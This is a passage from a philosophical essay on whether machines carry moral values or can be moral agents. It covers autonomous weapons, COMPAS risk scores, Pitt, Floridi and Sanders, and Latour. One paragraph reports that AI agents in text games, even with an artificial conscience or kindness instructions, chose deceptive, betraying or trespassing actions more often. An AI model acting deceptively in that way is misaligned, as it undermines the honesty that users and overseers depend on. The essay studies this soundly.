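If Burri is right, delegation is not always wrong. But someone could agree that any wrong lies in the delegation and still think that delegating a killing is wrong in itself, just as bribery is wrong in itself although there is nothing wrong with money. This view is more plausible than condemning the machine, since the same drone could search for lost walkers if it carried a camera instead of a missile. The drone is therefore not bad in itself, though it may be wrong for anyone to delegate killing to it.

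### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The chair of the treaty's expert group told a UN meeting that on 4 September 2026 the group had adopted by consensus a report on its three years of work, including draft elements of an international instrument (United Nations, 2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026).

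The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention needs the consent of all 128 parties.

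The states have not agreed that any autonomous weapon is unacceptable in itself. Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), saw the experts' text as a basis for banning some of these weapons and regulating others. But in August the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) asked the experts to add a ban on weapons that target people directly, so the draft apparently had none then. Anews reported that after the November conference the Red Cross was still calling for this ban, along with a ban on unpredictable weapons.

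Manufacturers could escape a ban on unpredictable weapons by making their weapons predictable. A ban on targeting people would cover even a perfectly accurate machine, so it comes closest to Wallach's view. States could still vote for it on practical grounds, such as the fear that terrorists will obtain such weapons. The ban would then make the weapons *mala prohibita* even though the states had not agreed that they are *mala in se*.

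### Weizenbaum on judges and therapists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He thought a computer should not replace a person in any role that calls for respect, understanding and love. A computer might sometimes reach the same decision as a judge, he wrote, but on a basis that no human being should accept. Purves and his colleagues later made a similar objection to weapons.

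This criterion is hard to apply. It seems right about a judge who passes sentence, and the woman who wanted a van might say that a lender also owes her some understanding. But a person who cannot sleep and has no therapist to call might reasonably prefer a program to nothing, and it is not obvious that providing one wrongs them. Weizenbaum also opposed projects that met no pressing need and had irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects. His example was speech recognition, which people who cannot use a keyboard now rely on. Because his objection depended on a forecast of harms and benefits, it was not an objection to speech recognition in itself.

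### Facial recognition

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a complete ban on facial recognition in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). People cannot easily hide or change their faces to avoid being tracked, as they could by leaving a phone at home. Governments already hold photographs of most adults, and cameras already cover many streets, so combining them into a system that tracks everyone would cost little. Hartzog and Selinger argue that people who suspect such tracking will stay away from protests and meetings even if nobody is watching them. They reject a warrant requirement as an alternative to a ban, because they expect limited uses to spread once the system exists.

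These dangers are serious, but they come from identifying people in public without their consent, which a phone does not do when it compares its owner's face with a stored record. Hartzog and Selinger can reply that convenient uses like this accustom people to the technology and make harmful uses easier to introduce. If they are right, a legislature has good reason to forbid all uses, just as it may forbid people to keep dynamite at home even though a farmer who blows up a tree stump wrongs nobody.

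## The argument that machines are neutral tools

People who think machines are neutral tools would not call even dynamite or facial recognition bad. Costa and Andrade (2024) report in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* that engineers and scientists often take this view. Costa and Andrade regard Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, as its best defender. Pitt named his main paper on the subject after a bumper sticker from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby: "Guns don't kill, people kill." The paper is a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection, *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which also contains a well-known argument against neutrality.

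### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Honesty is a value for someone who wants to be honest and mostly acts accordingly. With this definition, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To have a value is to prefer some state of affairs and to act because of that preference.
2. Objects have no preferences, so an object could at most contain the values of the people who made it.
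3. Nobody can point to such a value in an object.
4. Even if objects contained values, each would contain those of so many people that nobody could tell them apart.
5. Therefore objects either contain no values or contain them in a sense too trivial to matter.

To support the third premise, Pitt imagines looking for a designer's values in the drawing of a bridge. The drawing gives the bridge's height, but only as a number, just as it gives the depth of the roadbed. The values can't be found in the finished bridge either, because it consists of bricks and stone, and a value has no colour or weight. The same argument could apply to the loan program. Its code contains the cut-off of 0.9, perhaps next to a number that sets the width of the clerk's screen, and the first number shows no more sign of greed than the second.

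The fourth premise relies on how companies make things. Managers decide to bid for a contract, engineers argue over designs, and other people decide how to build and sell the product. Each of these decisions involves a value, because choosing an option means preferring it. Users then add their own values. Virginia Tech's football stadium may stand for prestige to the university's president and for a career in professional sport to the players. Pitt thinks these values belong to the president and the players, not to the stadium.

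Pitt says that it would be cheating to win the argument by definition. But Costa and Andrade think he does this anyway, because he defines a value as a kind of motivation, and everyone agrees that bridges have no motivations. His opponents claim only that a bridge's design favours some outcomes over others.

The demand to point to the value is also too strict. Nobody can tell from the gold in a wedding ring that it belonged to your mother, but the fact that it did is still a reason to look after it. Similarly, the number 0.9 does not look like a preference for the bank, but anyone who knows how much a default costs can work out that it protects the bank from losses, whereas the width of the screen doesn't protect anyone.

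However many people work on a thing, their reasons for working on it can differ from its purpose. One engineer on a sea wall may want a promotion and another may want to live near the coast, but both build it high enough to keep out the expected flood. Even if a design did balance many values, it might not stay balanced. An essay published by OEB, a conference on learning technology, compares this kind of neutrality to a ball held still by equal forces, which rolls as soon as one becomes stronger.

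Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality to escape responsibility. If a driver's brakes fail and she hits a child, he says, the fault lies with her for neglecting them or with whoever made or inspected them badly, but never with the brakes. This is a fair warning, but people can also use neutrality as an excuse. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, notes that scientists and engineers sometimes appeal to it to defend unrestricted research on dangerous technologies, arguing that only the people who misuse them are to blame.

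### Weaker forms of neutrality

In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2011), the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn defend a weaker form of neutrality. They argue that tools are never moral agents or parts of moral agents, and that they have at most instrumental value, meaning they are good only for achieving something else. But they accept that a tool can affect how people should judge an act. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains a nuclear bomb. Millions of people die if it does, but nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. His intention is the same in both cases, but many people would say he does something worse if the bomb is real.

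This view is easier to defend than Pitt's because it does not require treating the bomb as irrelevant. It also fits the loan program. A prejudiced clerk can turn away perhaps ten people a day, while a program with the same fault can turn away thousands, which makes the bank's decision to use it more serious. But Peterson and Spahn's example assumes that an act's results affect how wrong it is. Someone who judges acts only by their intentions would say that the terrorist acts equally badly in both cases, so the bomb makes no moral difference.

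The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion about robots for different reasons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a deliberately provocative title, she argues that robots are property. People design, build, own and operate them, and set a robot's goals directly or by deciding how it will learn, so they are responsible for what it does. She worries that people who treat robots as persons will neglect real people and hold manufacturers and owners less responsible than they should.

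Calling robots property settles who should answer for them, but it does not make them neutral. An army owns its landmines, and Johnson still calls landmines far from neutral. Bryson is also partly giving advice. She wants manufacturers to build robots to which nobody will owe anything, which suggests they could build another kind. Her view therefore allows that some future machine might be more than a tool, although she thinks making one would be a mistake.

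### The Long Island bridges

The best-known example in this debate is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, the official who planned the parkways, began building the bridges in the 1920s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner wrote that some of them leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Moses's biographer Robert Caro had reported that Moses did this deliberately to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach, a large public park he had built. Winner concluded that the bridges themselves enforced social inequality.

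Pitt replies that if Moses had these prejudices, they were in Moses and not in the concrete. He imagines a manufacturer who responds to the low bridges by designing a lower, cheaper bus. He is right that nobody would say Moses's values were in that bus, but it is not surprising that people would describe the bus and the bridges differently, since the bridges served Moses's purpose and the bus would defeat it.

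Historians and sociologists later questioned the facts. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the authorities already banned buses and trucks from the parkways, whatever the height of the bridges, and that low bridges were common on such roads. In the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses to Jones Beach, which evidently took another road. But in 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances and found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were on average about a foot lower than those on similar parkways north of the city. This supports Caro's story a little, though it doesn't show why Moses wanted them lower.

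Most philosophers treat the story as a thought experiment, so they do not much mind whether it is true. But the history matters if an object's values depend on what its designers intended. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue in their chapter of the same collection that an object embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its design can promote the value when people use it properly. If Moses made the bridges low for ordinary engineering reasons, they do not embody racism on this account, even if they kept Black families from the beach.

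Van de Poel and Kroes's clearest example of an object that embodies a good value is a sea dike. Its function is to protect people from floods, and engineers calculate its height from the level of safety the law requires. A bread knife, by contrast, may help someone stay healthy, but its function is only to cut. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, can protect the paintings in a museum, but people can properly use it for many other things, so they think it does not embody the value of protecting paintings. They therefore reject neutrality without claiming that every tool carries a moral value. Under their second condition, a badly designed pacemaker does not embody concern for human life, however kind its designers were.

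Pitt's best answer is that this account confirms his view. If the dike embodies safety only because engineers wanted people to be safe, safety is the engineers' value, and the dike is a heap of earth that serves it. Both sides agree about what the engineers wanted and what the dike does, so the disagreement here is partly about words. But an advantage of van de Poel and Kroes's way of speaking is that an inspector can ask whether a dike is safe before a flood tests it, and the answer depends on the dike as well as on what its engineers wanted.

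### Objects that outlast their makers

The bridges also outlasted Moses, who died in 1981. Lee Koppelman, a later planner, complained that Moses had made sure buses could never use his parkways. New York's subway is a less disputed example. Its builders gave most stations stairs and no lift. Few New Yorkers today would say people in wheelchairs should stay at home, but the stairs still keep many wheelchair users out of the subway, and rebuilding the stations would be very expensive. Critics of neutrality conclude that an object can keep giving one group an advantage after everyone who preferred that group has died or changed their mind. If so, it isn't trivial to say that the object carries a value.

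Pitt could reply that the stairs have lasting effects but no values. A landslide can block a road for fifty years, and nobody says it has values. If the city could afford lifts and does not build them, the people to criticise are today's officials, who have chosen to spend the money on something else. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the builders' attitudes survive in the stairs. But people designed the stairs, unlike the landslide, and could have designed them so that more people could use them. Calling the stairs value-laden draws attention to this without excusing the officials.

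Software can last in the same way. If the managers who chose the loan program's cut-off all left the bank, the program would keep refusing the same applicants. Their successors would be responsible for checking it, but until they did, the refusals would still follow the former managers' preference.

### When good people do bad things

Morrow formulates neutrality as the claim that a new technology can have bad results on balance only if people have vicious preferences, such as a wish to harm the innocent, or act out of ignorance. Even the Nazi gas chambers could count as neutral in this sense, since nobody without vicious preferences would have built them. Morrow gives the argument for the claim before attacking it. An invention does nothing unless people use it or react to its possible use. If users knew the result would be bad, they wanted something bad, and if they did not know, their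 ignorance explains the result.

He answers with a simple model from economics, in which an invention makes something easier to do, so people do more of it. His example is a woman who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel takes away one point. After the journey there and back, Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, so she sees the local show. If a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, and she goes there instead. Her tastes haven't changed, and nobody has forced her to do anything.

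Morrow argues that a new technology can lead even decent people to do harm. Suppose ten crews fish in one lake and agree to limit their catch. With the old nets, a crew that broke the agreement would earn an extra 100 dollars a week, which is not worth a quarrel with the neighbours. A new net raises this to 1,000 dollars. One crew gives in because it has debts, the others follow because there will soon be no fish left to save, and the lake is empty within a few years. Nobody was cruel, and they all knew what was happening. Morrow also argues that technologies can encourage short-sightedness, because people tend to give too little weight to future benefits.

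Pitt would say that each crew still chose to break its promise, since machines do not make anyone do anything. He could add that the empty lake does not prove that there was a value in the net. Both points seem right, but Morrow can accept them. He is attacking the idea that regulators need to worry only about bad or ignorant users, and a government deciding whether to allow the net has to consider what ordinary crews will do with it. (Bruno Latour went further and thought that a person holding a gun becomes a different agent.)

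### Risk scores in court

American courts use computer programs to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of these programs, COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 47.7 per cent of white defendants and 28.0 per cent of Black defendants.

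Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. Among defendants with medium or high scores in ProPublica's own data, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so by this measure the program treated the two groups almost equally.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how both sides could be right. Any score that sorts people into high and low risk obeys this equation:

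FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags as high risk. The base rate (*p*) is the share of the whole group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.

Suppose two groups of 600 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both.

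| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Reoffenders whom the program flags (65%) | 195 | 156 |
| All the people it flags | 325 | 260 |
| People it flags who do not reoffend | 130 | 104 |
| All the people who do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 130/300, about 43% | 104/360, about 29% |

The program is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a harmless person in the first group is much more likely to get a high score. A programmer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent, but if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the program would flag only 130 of that group's 300 reoffenders instead of 195. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags a harmless person.

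The equation makes this choice unavoidable but does not settle it. Pitt would say that the choice belongs to Northpointe and the courts that bought the program, not to the tool. They are certainly to blame if it was a bad one. A court could also use the same scores more kindly, for instance to offer people help with housing instead of keeping them in jail. A false positive would then cost the public some money, but no one would lose their freedom.

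But a judge's good intentions can't change the program's pattern of errors. If she relies on its scores to decide whom to jail, she will jail a larger share of the harmless people in one group than in the other, whatever she thinks about race. In this sense the program favours one measure of fairness over another, whichever judge uses it. Van de Poel and Kroes might hesitate to say that it embodies unfairness, because there is no reason to think that Northpointe wanted unequal false positive rates. This makes their condition about intention look too strict for software, which can treat people unequally in ways that its designers never considered.

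The base rates should also be treated with caution, because ProPublica could count only the crimes that appeared in official records, and these depend partly on where the police look. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its residents will be recorded as reoffending, even if people elsewhere reoffend just as often.

### Agents in text games

Pitt's definition of a value may fit some AI systems better than it fits bridges. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that he connects values with decisions. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent ranks its options and picks one. They argue that an agent embodies the value of honesty if it has a model of honesty that reliably makes it rank honest options above dishonest ones.

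Evidence cited for this argument comes from experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, in which AI agents played 134 text games. In each game the player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. In one scene a villain with a rifle turns his back, and the player can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs from under him. Killing him is one of the game's goals, so an agent that has learned only to pursue such goals will tend to shoot.

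In 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text games, to test whether agents behave morally. In later games, Pan and colleagues gave one agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements. It scored each possible action for immorality, and the agent was less likely to choose actions with higher scores. The agent with the conscience behaved better than the same kind of agent without one in ten of thirteen categories, including killing and stealing, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong.

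The researchers also tested GPT-4, a large language model, with an instruction to be kind and not to lie, steal or harm anyone. It behaved better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. It behaved best when they also told it not to care about the game's goals. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not report how large any of these differences were, so the results show that such methods can change an agent's behaviour, but not how reliably.

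Pitt could answer that the conscience contains other people's judgements as numbers, and that the agent endorses none of them. This seems reasonable for the game-playing agents, and Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that they have beliefs or desires. The instruction to GPT-4 is an even weaker counterexample, because another user could tell the same model to be ruthless. A tool that is kind or ruthless on request is close to what defenders of neutrality mean by a neutral tool.

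Later experimenters labelled the Jiminy Cricket games by type of moral concern, and found they could steer agents towards a chosen type without making them play worse. Chatbot developers also train their models to follow certain standards before anyone uses them, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Pitt can still say these standards belong to the developers. But a user who asks such a model for help gets answers that favour the developers' values as well as her own, even if she has never heard of the developers.

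## The argument that machines can be moral agents without minds

Pitt argues that bridges have no values because they prefer nothing, and most people would say the same of an email filter. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, are happy to grant this. They think a program can do good and evil even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will, and they call their view "mind-less morality". The argument goes roughly as follows:

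1. People can describe a thing only by attending to some of its features and ignoring the rest.
2. A thing is an agent, under a given description, if that description shows it to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive.
3. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
4. Some programs meet both conditions under a suitable description.
5. Therefore some programs are moral agents, whether or not they have minds.

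### Levels of abstraction

Suppose a collector describes a used car by its number of previous owners, a mechanic by its engine, and an economist by its running costs. All three descriptions are accurate, but each leaves out what the others care about. Floridi and Sanders call the set of features used in a description a level of abstraction, a term they take from computer science. Each feature, such as the number of previous owners, is an "observable" with a defined range of possible values.

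If an observer records only who or what started a change, a woman who knocks down a wall looks the same as an earthquake that does so. Nobody wants to call an earthquake an agent, so this level leaves out too much. They therefore add three observables:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the thing can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
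- **Adaptability:** experience can change the rules by which its state changes.

The loan program is interactive, because it takes in applications and returns decisions. If the bank trained it once and never updated it, it would lack the other two properties. But suppose it retrains itself every night on the bank's latest repayment records. A woman who scored 0.88 in March might then score 0.91 in June with the same file, because other people with little borrowing history had repaid their loans. Someone who watched the applications, decisions and repayments over those months would see all three properties.

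### A machine made of matchboxes

Their best example is Menace, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Each box contains coloured beads, with a different colour for each possible move. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the colour played to each box used, and after a win, three extra beads.

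Suppose a box contains two red, two blue and two green beads, so each move has a 1 in 3 chance. Menace plays red and loses, so a red bead is removed, leaving one red bead out of five. The next time this position comes up, it plays green and wins. The box now has one red, two blue and five green beads, so the chance of playing red has fallen to 1 in 8 and the chance of green has risen to 5 in 8. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

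Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much of this the observer sees.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No, because one game cannot show any learning | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes, because its play improves | Yes |
| The games and the contents of the boxes | Yes | Yes | No, because the rule "draw a bead at random" never changes | No |

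An observer who can see into the boxes realises that Menace has been following one rule and that only the beads have changed. Floridi and Sanders think software works the same way. A programmer who reads the code sees fixed instructions for updating some numbers, while a customer who can't read it sees a program that learns. Floridi and Sanders consider the customer's view appropriate for most modern software, because its makers hide the code.

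### Good and evil as a threshold

To get from agents to moral agents, they imagine a security camera that shows H and W looking after hospital patients. Both record how a patient is doing, make decisions without waiting for orders, and change their methods when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is a program, but the camera doesn't show which is which. They argue that if killing and curing are moral actions when a person performs them, an observer at this level has no grounds for denying that they are moral actions when a program performs them.

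They then define good and evil with a formula. Someone chooses a function *f* of the observables and a tolerance *t*. The agent is morally good if *f* never exceeds *t*, and evil if it ever does.

For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder, and *t* the percentage its users will tolerate. Suppose it sorts 1,000 messages a day and *t* is 2 per cent. If it misfiles 14 messages on Monday, 9 on Tuesday and 23 on Wednesday, it becomes an evil agent on Wednesday, when *f* reaches 2.3 per cent. If the users had set *t* at 3 per cent, it would have been good on all three days. The filter's behaviour determines the value of *f*, but people have to decide what *f* measures and where to set *t*, and both decisions require moral judgement. They might decide, for example, that hiding a letter from a hospital counts as much as letting through fifty advertisements.

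The filter counts as evil if it crosses the threshold on a single afternoon in ten years, which seems harsh. *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, mentions a more familiar idea, that an agent is evil if most of its intentions or actions are. But then someone has to decide which period to count and whether to include what the agent may do in future. The threshold avoids this problem, and users who want to be lenient can raise the tolerance.

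A more serious difficulty is that *f* can include only what somebody observes. The woman who wanted a van would complain that the program refuses people who would have repaid. The bank cannot tell from its records how often this happens, because people who never got a loan have nothing to repay. It could find out by lending to 200 applicants whom it would normally refuse and counting the repayments. Until it does, a threshold based on its records will reflect only the defaults, and the program can count as morally good no matter how many people like her it turns away.

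### Goals, intentions, freedom and blame

Floridi and Sanders reply to four possible objections about what a program lacks. They answer the one about goals briefly, arguing that an observer can add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables and that many programs will show it. A chess program, for instance, pursues checkmate.

Floridi and Sanders call intentions a "nice but unnecessary condition" for moral agency. Nobody can look directly into another agent's mind, so they prefer to judge agents by what an observer can see. For them, whether an agent meant to do harm matters later, when people ask if it deserves blame. But people do find out about intentions from observable evidence. A jury deciding between murder and an accident looks at threats, purchases and lies. The difficulty of seeing into minds is therefore a weak reason for leaving intentions out of the definition of a moral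 agent.

They also say that artificial agents are free in the relevant sense, because they are not deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This is their least convincing answer. Menace could have drawn a green bead instead of a red one, but a roulette ball could also have landed on another number, and that doesn't make it free. Saying that Menace would have acted differently if it had *chosen* differently assumes that it chooses.

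Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but they deny that blame is all there is to morality. Parents tell small children that they have done something wrong long before the children are responsible for what they do. In Greek legend, Oedipus tried not to kill his father or marry his mother but ended up doing both. Floridi and Sanders regard him as the source of these evils, and so accountable for them, but not morally responsible, because moral responsibility also depends on what he intended.

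This distinction is useful, but their examples don't support everything they want to conclude from it. Parents correct a small child partly because they expect the child to understand one day. Oedipus understood right and wrong but didn't know who his parents were. His case shows that someone who *can* be responsible may be blameless on a particular occasion. An email filter can never be responsible for anything, so it is less clear why the evil it causes should count as its own moral action.

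### What to do with a bad program

They propose three sanctions for artificial agents that misbehave. People can monitor and modify the program, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. They compare these with the social disapproval, isolation and execution that societies have used on people, and note that antivirus software already repairs, quarantines and deletes infected files. They also think most of the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics for its members would make sense as a specification for programs.

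They recommend this approach because it can be very hard to find a human culprit. A company may assemble a filter from parts that other firms wrote, update it for years and let it learn from its users. If the filter starts hiding important messages, an investigator could spend months looking for a guilty programmer who may not exist. An engineer who treats the filter as the source of the trouble can simply repair it.

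But someone who missed a job offer because the filter sent it to the junk folder may also want an apology or compensation, and deleting the filter provides neither. The philosophers do not claim that it does, and they think the people who create such agents have responsibilities of their own.

### Latour's new actor

Bruno Latour reached a stronger conclusion with a different argument. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he discussed the slogan that Pitt borrowed from the gun lobby and its opposite, that guns kill people. He thought both slogans assume that the person and the gun stay the same when they come together. Suppose an angry man only wants to hurt someone, but he picks up a nearby gun and then decides to kill. The man now has a new goal, and the gun has changed too, from an object lying in a drawer to a weapon in his hand. Latour attributed the killing to a new actor made up of the man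 and the gun.

In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Bruno Latour counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens. One of his favourite examples is the speed bump. A university that wants drivers to slow down on its campus can post a police officer on the road or lay a ridge of concrete across it. Drivers may slow down for the officer out of respect for the law and for the ridge to protect their suspension, but they slow down either way. He says the officer's job has passed to the concrete.

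Latour's account is the most radical form of the claim that machines act as humans do. Floridi and Sanders have a test for agency, which a speed bump fails, and they still reserve responsibility for beings with intentions. Latour describes people and things in the same terms from the start. On his account, a machine can act in the same sense as people without learning or even containing a computer, because acting requires nothing that only people have.

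His approach makes it easier to notice everything that contributes to a result. *The material agency of a large language model* (2025) takes a similar view of chatbots and draws attention to the workers, technology companies and physical surroundings that users do not see. But making a difference is not enough for moral agency. Rain can make a difference to a car crash, but nobody thinks it acted wrongly. After the shooting, a court will try the man and keep the gun as evidence, and it is hard to see how it could deal with a combined actor without separating the two again.

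Latour would probably not have minded. He denied that he was proposing an absurd symmetry in which people and things are alike. He wanted researchers to stop assuming, before they investigate, that human intentions do all the work and that objects merely obey. Taken in this way, his symmetry is a method for studying society and does not imply that guns can do wrong. Brey (2014) keeps the method's main benefit without the talk of agency, by calling objects that affect how people act "moral factors". (Verbeek revised Latour's idea in a similar spirit.)

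### Sullins's robots and Moor's four grades

The American philosopher John Sullins requires more of a moral agent than Floridi and Sanders do, but less than a human mind. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) gives three conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must be explainable only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot that cares for an old man might qualify if it acted on its own, if people could explain its actions only by saying that it was trying to help him, and if it behaved as though looking after him was its duty.

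Some current AI agents may come close to meeting Sullins's conditions. They can work for hours without further instructions, and nobody can explain much of what they do by listing the billions of numbers inside them, so even engineers talk about what an agent is "trying" to do. Many also apologise for mistakes and warn users about risks. But an actor who plays a nurse also behaves as though he has duties to a patient. If good acting is enough for Sullins's third condition, the condition is too easy to meet. If it is not, somebody has to find out whether real understanding lies behind the behaviour, and that requires the kind of theory of mind that Sullins's conditions were supposed to avoid.

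Sullins compares robots with guide dogs, which people also shape for a purpose, through breeding and training, and he thinks a good guide dog deserves moral praise. Balogh (2019) challenges the comparison in *Probing Networked Agency*. One difference is that a dog has wants of its own, which its trainer has to work with, and can suffer if the trainer treats it badly. Sullins also concludes that a robot that meets his conditions would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. This claim goes much further than Floridi and Sanders do, and his conditions hardly seem strong enough to support it, since none requires that anything can go well or badly for the robot.

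James Moor was more cautious in 2006, when he set out four grades of ethical machine. The loan program belongs to the lowest grade. Moor's own example of that grade was a robot jockey in Qatar, where camel owners had used small boys as riders, some of them in conditions close to slavery. The robots only rode camels, but they made it possible to free the boys. The second grade, implicit ethical agents, includes an autopilot that warns the crew when the plane is too low and pharmacy software that reports dangerous drug combinations.

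A machine of the third grade, the explicit ethical agent, has to work out for itself what is right. Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen made an early attempt at one, a program called Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each action would give each person, how long it would last and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies these figures, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The fourth grade is the full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) reports that researchers trying to build ethical machines disagree about which of the last three grades to aim for.

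Most current AI systems reach the second grade, since their developers train them to refuse certain requests. The best language models plausibly reach the third. Unlike Jeremy, they don't need a user to supply the figures. They can notice that a request raises an ethical problem, set out the considerations on each side and decide a case nobody prepared them for. A sceptic can reply that the written reasoning may have little to do with what produced the answer, in which case the model only looks like an explicit ethical agent. Nobody has shown that any machine reaches the fourth grade. Anyone who agrees with Véliz that acting for ethical reasons requires feeling will say that language models have not reached the third either.

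### Whose level counts?

Menace is an agent only while its boxes are closed. Critics find it strange that anything's moral standing should depend on whether people can see how it works. A bank could apparently decide whether its loan program is a moral agent by choosing whether to publish the code.

Floridi and Sanders deny that all levels are equally good, saying that people can compare them and prefer one that is more informative or better suited to their purpose. But Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that no level is natural, and that the one they use for morality is too artificial and too simple to capture what morality is. The hospital camera illustrates his complaint, because it makes H and W look the same by leaving out what might distinguish them, such as whether either understood that the patient would die.

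They have a good reply, which is that the same could happen to people. If a neuroscientist could see every cell in a woman's brain, her learning might consist of fixed physical laws operating on changing connections, like the beads in Menace's boxes. She would no longer count as adaptive at that level, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped being a moral agent. So seeing the mechanism cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. But this also suggests that people consider the woman a moral agent at every level, including those at which it doesn't show, so their judgment doesn't depend on what an observer happens to see.

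### Filters, thermostats and chatbots

Some very simple devices meet the three criteria. Floridi and Sanders accept that a learning email filter is an agent, and so is a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients and adjusts its own rules. They do not think this makes everything an agent, because most things are not agents at any level. A magnetic knife strip on a kitchen wall, for example, does not learn and does nothing without a stimulus.

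The criteria also exclude some machines that one might expect them to include. After training, a large language model that keeps no memory between conversations answers only when someone writes to it and starts every conversation with the same rules. An observer of many separate conversations could therefore find it neither autonomous nor adaptive. It would not be an agent at that level, although it can discuss the ethics of euthanasia and an email filter cannot. An AI agent that keeps notes and runs for hours would meet the criteria. Learning from experience seems to have little to do with whether a machine can do wrong, since a person who lost the ability to form new memories could still be cruel, though it is important when people decide how closely to supervise a machine.

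### The missing designers

Deborah Johnson counts computers as moral entities but not as agents. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, she and the computer scientist Miller (2008) object to descriptions that separate a computer system from the people who design and use it. The loan program can be described at a level where it appears to act alone, but that description leaves out the managers who chose the cut-off, and they are the people a regulator needs to talk to. Johnson and Miller argue that a machine remains a product of human decisions however independently it behaves.

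Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, test this argument by comparing the user's view with the designer's. They treat a program as a table that controls what it does. A row might pair a situation with a response, such as "if the score is below 0.9, refuse". If the program cannot change the table, its designer can see that it only carries out what the designer wrote. They argue that such a program is not a moral agent, even if it surprises its users, and that its designer is fully responsible for it. Other programs can change part of the table, and one might eventually be able to change all of it. They argue that a designer who releases a program that can change the whole table still has a strong moral responsibility for what it does.

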